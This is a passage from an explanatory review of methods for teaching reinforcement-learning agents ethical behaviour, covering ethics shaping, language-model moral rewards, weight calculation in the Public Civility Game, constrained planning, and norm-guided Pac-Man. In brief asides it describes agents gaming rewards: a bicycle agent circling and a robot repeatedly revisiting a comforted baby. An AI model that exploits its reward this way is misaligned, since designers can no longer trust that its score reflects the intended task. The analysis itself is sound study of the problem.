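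A more serious problem is that the human policy depends on differences between counts, not proportions. If people went up 40 times and down 37 times, the formula makes going down 19³, or 6,859, times less likely than going up. The robot could be penalised for a move that people made almost half the time. Griffith and colleagues' formula assumes that each state has one right action, but someone out for a walk can usually go in several acceptable directions. Wu and Lin do not give their threshold values or report how often the robot was penalised for harmless moves.

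### Milk, cats and elderly people

In the first experiment, Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 room to reach milk in the opposite corner. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's cell comforts the baby, while entering any other baby's cell hurts it. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happens to the babies.

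The robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones with ethics shaping than without it, on average over 1,000 runs. The additional aims did not significantly slow how quickly it learned the route. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it learned from. Wu and Lin explain that the simulated people reacted only to babies next to them, whereas reinforcement learning carries rewards back to earlier decisions, so the robot can plan a route.

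In this room, however, the robot loses little task reward by behaving well. There are 48,620 shortest routes, all 18 steps long, so the robot has many equally fast ways to go round a baby. Even a two-step detour reduces its task reward by only 2. The experiment does not show whether the penalties would still prevent wrongdoing if it earned the robot much more task reward.

The other two experiments put the agent in a car that is faster than the surrounding traffic. The agent receives a reward of -20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight. It observes its lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle in its own lane and the lanes on either side. In Driving and Avoiding, it also observes the nearest wounded cat in each of those lanes. Ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit, without a significant change in collisions or task reward.

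In Driving and Rescuing, elderly people with dementia replace the cats, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people than the unshaped agent and had about as many collisions. Its task reward was slightly lower, because the car loses the bonus for driving straight when it changes lanes to reach someone.

### What the "human" data contained

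The human data in these experiments was synthetic. Wu and Lin generated the "human" trajectories for Grab a Milk from random walks that followed two rules, each with probability 0.95: avoid quiet babies, and go to a crying baby if one is adjacent. They then credited the agent with learning to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones. The experiments therefore show that ethics shaping can transfer a rule from data to an agent, but they do not test whether most human behaviour is ethical, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

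The driving data show how much this choice matters. The simulated drivers in Driving and Avoiding put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions. Many people would reject that priority, but ethics shaping cannot detect that it is wrong. The method also worked about equally well with opposite rules, since the agent learned to steer away from cats and towards elderly people.

The designer must also still do part of the work that the method was meant to remove. Wu and Lin tried different values of cₙ and cₚ, among other settings, and report the best results. Choosing the best values requires someone to judge how many collisions or lane changes a rescue is worth.

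### What the state leaves out

The state in Grab a Milk is only the robot's coordinate. Because the babies do not move, this is enough for the robot to learn where they are, but the state does not record whether the robot has already comforted a baby. If the robot steps away from a baby it has comforted and then returns, the state is the same as on the first visit. With a shaping reward above 2, each return would gain the robot more reward than it lost on the two steps, much as the bicycle gained reward by riding in circles.

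The reward fades and stops once the robot makes the move as often as people do, which limits this loop. But the fading does not teach the robot to tell a baby that needs comfort from one that no longer does. Recording whether each of the five crying babies has been comforted would multiply the number of states by 32, from 100 to 3,200.

A further problem would arise if the babies moved and the records still contained only coordinates. People would enter a cell when it was empty and avoid it when a baby was there, so they would enter it less often than its neighbours. The formula could turn that modest difference into near certainty that people never enter the cell, and the robot would then be penalised for entering it even when it was empty. To learn the actual rule, the method needs data on what people saw as well as what they did.

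### From common behaviour to norms

Real data would remove the circularity but not the assumption that common behaviour is right. If nearly everyone slightly exceeds the speed limit on an empty motorway, ethics shaping will penalise an agent for obeying the limit. If few passers-by stop for an injured stranger, it may penalise stopping, although helping the injured is one of Wu and Lin's own examples of ethical behaviour. Many harmless actions are also rare, so it may penalise those too.

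Wu and Lin limit their claim to ethical decisions that do not depend on the agent's goal, such as not hitting animals while driving. They also require data from people with diverse goals, which helps remove biases specific to one activity but not biases that most people share.

They also respond to an argument by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) that inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer norms with a complex structure in time unless the state records enough history. Their remedy is to keep a queue of recent records, so the human policy changes when people's behaviour does. This can handle a norm that falls out of use, but not one that depends on what the agent did earlier.

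### A classifier trained on a comic strip

An agent can also learn norms from text that labels behaviour as good or bad. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip that contrasts Goofus's bad behaviour with Gallant's good behaviour. The classifier takes a description of an action and scores how well the action conforms to social norms. They call it a normative prior because it can bias an agent towards acceptable actions in tasks the comic doesn't cover.

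The ethics shaping experiments used three text-based worlds, treated as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) because the agent reads only a partial description of its surroundings. One method multiplied the task reward by a classifier's score. Another used policy shaping to adjust the agent's probabilities for each action.

In Superhero World, where violence is the shortest way to stop a bank robbery, agents with the multiplied reward almost always chose the peaceful route. In Clerk World, where a post office worker loses the reward for a form each time it helps someone, these agents hardly helped at all. Helping earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by any score still gives zero. The policy-shaping agent helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

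The classifier's average scores for individual actions show how unreliable it was in new settings:

| Action | Conforms to norms | Breaches norms |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated taking money almost as highly as helping teammates, and it rated going south as worse than beating an informant. The agent's behaviour also depended on the wording of the action descriptions. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowdworkers write three descriptions of each action. With one set of descriptions, an agent that otherwise preferred peaceful actions mixed them with violent ones.

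The measure of success in Playground World, where a child gets ready for a match, is also too generous. An action counts as normative if the task does not require it and it does not cause the task to fail. Making fun of teammates is normative by that definition, so we can infer little about the agents' behaviour from the finding that some took normative actions about 40% of the time. Later work still uses policy shaping, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies it to text-game agents after training.

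### Several reward functions and a few questions

Ethics shaping combines everyone's behaviour into one human policy, which hides disagreements. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, instead learn a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then asks a person to compare pairs of its own runs, and uses the answers to decide how much weight each reward function should get. If r(i) lists the rewards that run i earns under the different functions and w lists their weights, the person prefers run i to run j with probability

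e^(w·r(i)) ÷ (e^(w·r(i)) + e^(w·r(j)))

The agent starts with a belief about the weights and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer. It looks for pairs of runs whose comparison should rule out many possible weights whichever run the person prefers. Unlike Abel's agent, it learns the candidate functions from behaviour and uses the person's answers only to determine how to combine them.

In one test of MORAL, six lost people needed help in a room with a fire. The MORAL agent earned task reward only for using the extinguisher, and a reward function learned from 50 demonstrations expressed the norm of helping people. After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 of its 75 steps fighting the fire. An agent that learned only from comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent about 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 questions. MORAL had an advantage in this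 test because the other agent had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward.

Another test used one expert who helped people and one who cleaned floors, both of whom avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then answered every comparison in favour of the run with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because the reward functions learned from both experts discouraged breakage and their weights could not be negative. The researchers point out that this protection requires every learned reward function to produce safe behaviour. A fault shared by all the experts would also remain, since no combination of their reward functions would correct it. The experts were themselves trained agents and a formula supplied the answers, so this work does not test real human behaviour either.

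### Norms as explicit rules

People often do things because they enjoy or benefit from them, so the frequency of a behaviour alone is weak evidence of a norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) looks for behaviour that self-interest does not explain. For instance, an agent that walks past ripe apples on someone else's land may be following a rule against taking them. The learner models other agents as pursuing their own rewards while obeying shared rules, and updates the probability of each possible rule as it observes their behaviour.

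The rules can be prohibitions or obligations, and they can refer to past events and deadlines. One rule requires an agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps if it is more than 30% polluted. A reward that depends only on a coordinate could not express this rule.

The learner watched three experienced agents follow five rules and considered 68 candidate rules. After 75 steps, it had found 25% of the real rules on average, and 47% of the rules it accepted were real. After 300 steps, these figures were 83% and 32%, so further observation helped it find more real rules but also led it to accept many false ones.

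Some of the false rules came from situations that never arose. Because the agents cleaned the river regularly, the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. It also missed a real obligation to pay the cleaner in apples, giving it a probability of only about 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the learner took as a sign that there was no obligation. An action may be absent because a norm forbids it, because nobody had the opportunity, or because people tried and failed.

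Explicit rules have the advantage that a person can read and reject them, but they are not necessarily good rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents started with no established norms and came to agree on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that also learns explicit rules, but from a moral judge who corrects it case by case. Its rules therefore depend on the judge's views rather than on common behaviour.

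### Language models as a source of ethical rewards

More recent work has replaced records of behaviour with the judgements of language models. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, had GPT-3.5 rate events in a grid world from −10 to 10. It gave −3 for breaking a vase and −10 for killing a person. On a map with one route through ten vases and another through a person, the total penalties were therefore 30 and 10, so the route that killed the person was penalised less.

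When Wang asked the model to compare whole routes, it chose the one that broke the vases over the one that killed the person. Adding a small reward for the chosen route eventually led the agent to stop killing the person. The ratings had correctly ranked killing the person as worse than breaking a vase, but a reward function adds its values together, and the sizes of the ratings did not support that.

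Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, reused Wu and Lin's milk and rescue tasks. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge each action from five ethical perspectives, including consequentialism, deontology and care ethics, and combined its answers into a reward. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to keep the agent close to the policy it had already learned for the task, rather than to bring it closer to human behaviour, as Wu and Lin had done.

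Their milk task had an 8 by 8 grid and 11 babies. The state included the positions of the nearest crying and sleeping babies, so the agent had more information than Wu and Lin's robot. The agent learned the ethical aims almost perfectly but did not always find an ideal route. The language model sometimes identified a sleeping baby on the right, explained why crossing it would be wrong, and still recommended going right, even though going up would also have brought the robot closer to the milk. A handwritten reward of 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one worked better.

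The handwritten reward did worse in the rescue task. It gave 400 for each rescue and 20 for staying in lane, and the agent rescued many people but collided and changed lanes excessively. With the language model's reward, the agent made fewer rescues but balanced them better with safe driving. It also made more rescues than with the "human" feedback used for comparison, which again came from programmed rules. Dubey and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people would agree with the agent's decisions.

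Wang compared GPT-3.5's ratings with those of 15 people and found broad agreement on four of five events. The exception was eating in public, which some people pictured in a restaurant and others on public transport. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score the moral reasoning of language models during training, but does not validate the model's scores against human moral judgements.

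## How large a penalty must be: the Public Civility Game

Wu and Lin set the weight of their penalties by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best results. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate a weight that is certain to be large enough. They divide the designer's work into two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into rewards and penalties. Ethical embedding then adds these to the task reward with enough weight that an agent maximising the total behaves ethically. Their method covers only the embedding and takes the ethical rewards as given.

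### Putting ethics before the task

The method starts from a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), an MDP with several reward functions. In this one, R₀ is the reward for the task, R_N is a penalty for breaching a requirement, and R_E is a reward for praiseworthy actions. Each policy therefore has three expected returns, V₀, V_N and V_E.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if no other policy has a higher V_N or a higher V_E. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest V₀ among the ethical ones, so task performance matters only when choosing among policies that are equally good ethically. This standard is demanding because a policy that breaks no requirement but passes up a chance to do something praiseworthy counts as unethical, although people often regard such acts as optional.

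Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the designer combines the three:

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

The embedding problem is to find an ethical weight w for which every optimal policy is also ethical-optimal.

### Why a large enough weight exists

Let Vₑ stand for V_N + V_E, let π be an ethical-optimal policy and let ρ be an unethical one. Then π has the higher total return if

w > (V₀(ρ) − V₀(π)) ÷ (Vₑ(π) − Vₑ(ρ))

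The top of the fraction is how much the agent gains on the task by behaving unethically, and the bottom is how much worse it does ethically. Suppose the ethical policy scores 10 on the task and 0 on ethics, while the unethical one scores 14 and −2. The weight must then exceed 4/2, or 2. The unethical policy's total is 12 at a weight of 1 and 8 at a weight of 3, compared with 10 for the ethical policy at either weight.

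The denominator is always positive, so each unethical policy is suboptimal above some finite weight. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so any weight above the largest of these thresholds makes all the unethical ones suboptimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the full proof in a workshop version of the paper, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

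### Finding the weight

Checking every policy would take far too long, even in a small world, so the algorithm considers only the policies that are best for some weight, which together form the convex hull. On a graph of total return against weight, each policy is a straight line that starts at V₀ and has slope Vₑ. The optimal policy at any weight is the one with the highest line, so policies whose lines are never highest can be ignored. The ethical-optimal policy has the greatest slope, so once its line rises above the others it stays there.

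The algorithm has three steps:

1. It computes the part of the convex hull that matters, using a variant of value iteration, a standard method that works out the best return from each state. The variant keeps every combination of task and ethical returns that is best for some weight, instead of a single best return.
2. It picks out the policy with the highest ethical return.
3. It finds the weight at which this policy overtakes all the others on the hull.

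The workshop version simplifies the last step to comparing two policies, because the final policy to be overtaken is always the one with the second-highest ethical return on the hull. The designer then chooses a weight slightly above the crossing point, to interfere as little as possible with learning.

### What happened in the game

In the Public Civility Game, two agents called L and R start side by side on a small grid and head for their own goals. A piece of garbage blocks L's way. L can move or push the garbage forwards, left or right, while R follows a fixed rule. L's task reward is 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other step. L also receives an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and a penalty of 10 for throwing it at R.

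The algorithm found three policies on the relevant part of the hull:

| Policy | Task return | Penalties | Praise | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the garbage at R | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: spare R, but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The ethical policy has a higher return than the regimented one when the weight w exceeds 0.7, the point where 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained L with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. L learned to put the garbage in the bin on its way to the goal. In the workshop version, its returns settled at those of the ethical policy after fewer than 1,500 of 5,000 training runs.

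A weight of 0.25 would have been enough to protect R. The rest is there to make L tidy up.

The figure of 0.7 also depends on details that have nothing to do with civility. The workshop version gives a discount factor of 0.7, and with that factor the task returns in the table match routes of four, five and six steps, with the garbage reaching the bin on the fifth. For these routes, the ethical policy beats the regimented one only if

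w > 0.1 + 2(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.5, the weight would have to exceed 1.1, and an agent trained with a weight of 0.71 would not use the bin. Designers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons, such as faster learning, but changing it can undo the ethical embedding.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the ethical rewards being correct. L incurs a penalty when it pushes the garbage into the cell R occupies. If L left the garbage just in front of R, it would incur no penalty at any weight, even if doing so was inconsiderate.

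An ethical policy must also exist, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare to the principle that "ought" implies "can". This requires a single policy that is best on both penalties and praise. If L could reach the bin only by hitting R with the garbage on the way, no policy would be best on both. Praise could then offset penalties in the combined reward, and a large enough reward for tidiness would lead L to hit R.

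The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the number of states is finite. The algorithm also requires a model of how actions change the state, and the agent must learn an optimal policy for the combined reward.

### When harm is only a possibility

Return to the unethical policy that scores 14 on the task and −2 on ethics, and suppose it now causes the harm only with probability b. Its expected ethical return is −2b, so the ethical policy wins only if

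w > 2/b

| Probability of harm | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 200 |

This is the belief threshold from the sleeping-person example, solved for the penalty instead of the belief. The Public Civility Game shows a similar effect. In the workshop version, R stays put on the first step half the time, and the expected penalty for the unethical policy is −5 instead of −10. The weight must reach 0.52 before L stops throwing garbage at R, compared with 0.24 in the published version.

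With a fixed starting belief and a finite number of steps, an agent in a POMDP still has finitely many deterministic policies, so the proof holds. But no single weight works for every belief, because 2/b grows without bound as b approaches zero.

The designer might respond with an enormous weight, but careful behaviour usually carries some risk too. Suppose the careless policy causes harm with probability 0.1 and the careful one with probability 0.01, while doing nothing earns no task reward and causes no harm. Each harm still counts as −2 before weighting.

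| Weight | Careless | Careful | Do nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 9.8 | 0 | Careless |
| 100 | −6 | 8 | 0 | Careful |
| 1,000 | −186 | −10 | 0 | Do nothing |

Careful behaviour is optimal only for weights between about 22 and 500. Above 500, the agent does nothing. The theorem guarantees this, because doing nothing has the highest ethical return and is therefore the only ethical policy by definition. A designer who wants the robot to do its job carefully has to accept some risk and choose a weight within that range.

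Such a weight may not exist. Suppose the careless policy causes harm with probability 0.01 and the careful one with probability 0.008. The careful policy scores higher than the careless one only above a weight of 1,000, but it scores lower than doing nothing above 625. As the weight rises past 700, the agent switches directly from the careless policy to doing nothing. No weight makes the careful policy optimal, because it is not on the convex hull.

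### Searching for a weight in a larger world

In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) looked for a large enough weight when agents see only part of their world. They assume that such a weight exists. They first train a group of agents to put ethics strictly before the task. They then train new agents on the combined reward at a trial weight and check whether the new agents' total ethical return comes close to that of the first group. If it does, they try a smaller weight; if not, they try a larger one.

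Their test world is a game in which five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Some succeed in picking up an apple 85% of the time and others only 15%, so the weaker gatherers depend on a shared donation box. An agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each apple it donates and for each step it spends below 40 apples. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking an apple from the box without needing it. An agent therefore cannot gain reward by donating an apple and taking it back.

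A donation brings an immediate gain only if 0.7w exceeds 1, so the weight w must be above 1.43. The search produced a weight of 2.5 for a group with two strong gatherers and about 1.72 for a group with four. With these weights, all five agents survived in 100% of runs for the first group and 98% for the second, compared with 10% and 66% when the ethical reward had no weight. A weight of 5 reduced the agents' task returns and improved their ethical returns only slightly.

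This is good evidence that a moderate weight can work without full visibility, but it is weaker than the original guarantee. The search tests a few weights with a learning algorithm that may not find the best policy, and it relies only on the group's total ethical return. In the group with one weak gatherer, that agent's task return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the policy the designers were trying to reproduce. Since an agent loses reward for every step below the survival threshold, help may have reached the weak gatherer later.

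### Limiting harm instead of pricing it

Instead of choosing a weight, the designer can set a limit on harm. A constrained MDP asks for the policy with the highest task return among those whose expected harm C is no more than some limit d:

maximise V₀(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Limits and penalties are closely related. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to introduce a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

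V₀(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The term λd is the same for every policy, so for a given λ the agent maximises its task reward minus a penalty with weight λ. An algorithm can raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower λ while the agent stays well within it. The designer chooses how much harm to allow, and the algorithm finds the weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues used such multipliers to train their first group of agents.

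In the earlier example, carelessness has an expected harm of 0.2, care 0.02 and inaction 0. If expected harm is limited to 0.11, the best plan is to choose between the careless and careful policies by tossing a fair coin, which returns 12 on the task. The multiplier is about 22, the weight at which the two policies have the same total. A penalty of that size alone does not determine how often the agent should choose each policy, but the constraint does. Many people would also object to a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to be careful.

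A limit also still works when task returns grow. If every task return becomes ten times larger, a careless policy is worth 120 and a careful one 98 under a penalty weight of 100, so the agent becomes careless. Under a limit of 0.02, it remains careful. But a limit of zero has the same drawback as an enormous penalty, because only inaction satisfies it.

### Ethically compliant driving

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) builds constraints of this kind into planning. The designer describes the task as an MDP and writes the ethical requirements separately, and a planner finds the best policy that meets them. The planner represents a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and expresses each requirement as a condition on these numbers. If no policy meets the requirements, the problem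 has no solution and the designer has to reconsider them. With a penalty, some policy always has the highest total reward, so the designer would get no such warning.

They tried simplified versions of three ethical theories. The first, divine command theory, rules out any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The second, prima facie duties, assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and limits the expected total, so it is a constrained MDP of the kind described above. The third, virtue ethics, allows an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state.

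The tests used a simulated car in a city where 20% of roads, on average, have heavy pedestrian traffic. The car sees the traffic after turning onto a road and then chooses to drive 10 miles per hour below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 above it. An unconstrained car took the shortest route and always sped. Svegliato and colleagues call the resulting loss of task value the "price of morality", which here largely reflects longer journeys:

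| Requirement | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Imitate a cautious driver | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Imitate a cautious driver who avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

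Requiring the car to imitate a cautious driver reduced its performance by the same amount as requiring it never to speed and to slow down in heavy traffic. The first requirement represents virtue ethics and the second divine command theory, but both lead the car to drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. In these simulations, the designer's choice of rules mattered more than the ethical theory behind them.

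Under the duties framework, the car used the leeway that the tolerance allowed, because a limit gives an agent no reason to do better than the limit requires. It drove faster on the first road, though only some of the time in light traffic, and then behaved well for the rest of the trip.

Svegliato and colleagues also compared constraints with reward changes in a study of seven planning and robotics experts. The experts had to keep a car from committing certain minor violations more than once per trip on average, and from ever speeding in heavy traffic. When they set a constraint, every policy met the requirements and was optimal for the task. When they edited the reward, most policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Setting the constraint took 24 minutes on average, and editing the reward took 45.

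The study was small, and its task suited constraints because "at most once on average" is already a limit, which the experts could enter directly. A penalty sets how much time a violation must save to be worthwhile, so the number of violations varies with the route. A requirement such as "speed only if it saves at least ten minutes" might have suited a penalty better.

### Ranking objectives

A designer can also rank objectives without giving them weights. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024), the designer marks each moral value, such as honesty or greed, as positive, negative or neutral, and states whether each step promotes it, demotes it or does neither. Promoting a negative value counts as causing harm, and demoting it later counts as repairing harm. The agent first minimises harm and then does as much good as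 it can.

They illustrate the ranking with three policies:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1st |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2nd |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3rd |

Repairing harm cancels only part of it. If repair cancelled all of the harm, causing harm and then repairing it would be as good as never causing it, and the blue and green policies would tie on harm. The model weights all values equally, though, so demoting honesty counts the same as demoting politeness. It also has the problem of inaction, since an agent that must minimise expected harm first will give up any amount of good to avoid a tiny risk. Stojanovski and colleagues present the example without running experiments.

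A designer can avoid this by limiting how much task performance the agent may give up to behave ethically. In an extension of their planner for competing moral theories, Kolker and colleagues consider only policies that can reach the goal and whose expected cost stays under a set limit. The planner picks the most morally acceptable of these and breaks ties by lowest expected cost. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar similarly put the task first when reducing an agent's harmful side effects, and let the agent give up to a fixed amount of task reward to do so. Both approaches keep the agent working, but it will behave badly if behaving well requires a larger sacrifice than the limit allows.

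*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* represents moral goals, such as rescuing someone, as rewards. It enforces moral constraints with filters that block actions likely to violate them. A separate ranking of reasons, rather than the rewards, settles conflicts between obligations.

### Limits when the agent cannot see everything

Svegliato and colleagues note that a planner could use a POMDP where the state is partly hidden, but a strict prohibition then becomes hard to satisfy. Suppose the car's sensor mistakes heavy traffic for light traffic one time in ten and never makes the opposite mistake. When the sensor shows light traffic, the probability of heavy traffic is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. A rule that forbids any chance of driving at the speed limit in heavy traffic would force the car to drive slowly everywhere. A chance constraint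 instead caps the probability of a violation. If the cap were 3% on each road, the car could drive at the speed limit whenever its sensor showed light traffic.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole plan or to each decision. The robot outside the bedroom gains 4 from its shortcut and overlooks a sleeper one time in five. If it enters only when the room looks empty, it wakes someone in 6% of runs. Suppose the designer replaces the penalty with a 10% limit on waking someone, measured over all runs. The robot then has 4 percentage points to spare, and it sees a sleeper in 24% of runs, so its best policy is to enter whenever the room looks empty and also one in every six times it sees a sleeper.

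A penalty above 4 would prevent this behaviour, because the robot would lose more than it gained each time it knowingly woke someone. The designer can also fix the problem by applying the 10% limit again after the robot has looked. The robot may then enter when the room looks empty, since the risk is about 8%, but must stay out when it sees someone. Ho, Becker and colleagues developed recursively constrained POMDPs (2024), in which limits apply again as the agent acts and observes.

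Rules can also refer directly to the agent's belief, as in "enter only if the probability that someone is inside is below 10%". *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* expresses users' requirements as queries of this kind, with adjustable thresholds. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) combines a safety requirement with a separate reward for an agent that sees only part of its world and faces an opponent. Both let the designer state the requirement without converting it into units of task reward, but the agent still needs an accurate belief. If the robot wrongly believes that a room is almost certainly empty, it will enter under the 10% rule and wake the person inside.

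## Penalties for breaking a system of norms: the Pac-Man experiments

The method for finding a weight in the Public Civility Game starts from penalties that someone has already assigned. Assigning them was easy in that game because the only offence was throwing garbage at R, but it is harder for traffic law. A driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Applying those two rules requires two more, one that counts turning right as proceeding and one that counts moving within a metre of another object as unsafe. Whether a particular turn deserves a penalty depends on all four rules together.

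The Pac-Man experiments come from *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022). Neufeld's method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, to work out which actions break a system of norms written by the designer. The agent receives penalties for those actions.

### From norms to penalties

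The traffic example contains two kinds of norm. Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit conduct. Constitutive norms define what counts as what, usually by linking a concrete act, such as turning right, to a more abstract one, such as proceeding. A permission can be an exception to a prohibition, as the permission to turn right is.

Neufeld expresses these norms in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligation and permission, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn some of its conclusions. The logic has three kinds of rule:

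| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Its conclusion always follows | Turning right counts as proceeding |
| Defeasible | Its conclusion follows unless something overrides it | Do not proceed at a red light |
| Defeater | It blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite | You may turn right at a red light if it is safe |

The designer can also state which of two conflicting rules takes priority. The program then judges each action in four steps:

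1. It translates the current state into a list of facts, such as "there is a scared blue ghost in the cell to the left".
2. It adds the norms, along with strict rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. The theorem prover derives what follows from these facts and rules.
4. If the conclusions include a prohibition on the action, the agent receives a fixed penalty p. Otherwise it receives 0.

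The prover's running time grows linearly with the size of the theory. The program also needs no model of how actions change the world, because it evaluates each action from the current state.

Neufeld tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him. After eating a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for extra points. The basic norm was that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Constitutive norms linked this to actions in the game: eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating the ghost. If a scared blue ghost is on Pac-Man's left, the prover can derive that moving left is forbidden.

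A single penalty for eating the ghost would have had the same effect in this game, but the more abstract version is easier to change. To protect an orange ghost as well, Neufeld added one constitutive norm without changing the others. The penalty still covers only what the definitions cover, and Neufeld's norms describe one way of failing to be benevolent. Pac-Man could therefore trap a ghost in a corner for the whole game without incurring a penalty.

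### When the size of the penalty matters

Neufeld takes the definition of an ethical policy from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues and applies it to a single ethical reward. Let N(π) be the expected number of breaches under policy π, with later breaches discounted. The policy's ethical return is then

V_N(π) = p × N(π)

Changing p from −1 to −100 multiplies every policy's ethical return by 100, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. The ethical policies are the ones with the fewest expected breaches, whatever the size of the penalty.

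One of Neufeld's agents directly uses this result. It estimates each action's task return and ethical return separately. Among the actions with the best ethical return, it picks the one with the best task return, so the size of p never affects its choice.

The other agent adds the two returns, with a weight w on the ethical one, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did. Here the size of the penalty does matter, because each breach subtracts w × |p| from the combined return. Suppose eating a ghost adds 200 points and changes nothing else. With p = −1, the weight must exceed 200 to stop the agent from eating the ghost, and with p = −50 it must exceed 4. If p is fixed at −1, as in Neufeld's work, the designer must therefore still choose w.

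### The small maze

The first experiment used a 5-by-3 grid with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moved at random. Pac-Man gained 500 points for winning and 200 for eating the ghost, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for each step. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

Neufeld compared the penalties with a normative supervisor, which uses the same theorem prover to block forbidden actions during play. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues designed the supervisor so that when no action complies with the norms, it allows only the actions that break them least.

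| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties, no supervisor | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties and supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The two penalised agents learned the same policy, so one row describes both. They ate a sixth as many ghosts as the unpenalised agent and scored only 8 points less. The unpenalised agent gained about 142 points per game by eating 0.709 more ghosts, but it won 13.5 percentage points less often. Since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, it lost about 135 points per game that way. Chasing the ghost therefore gained it almost nothing overall, so this game, like Wu and Lin's room of babies, is a mild test of whether penalties can outweigh the reward for breaking a norm.

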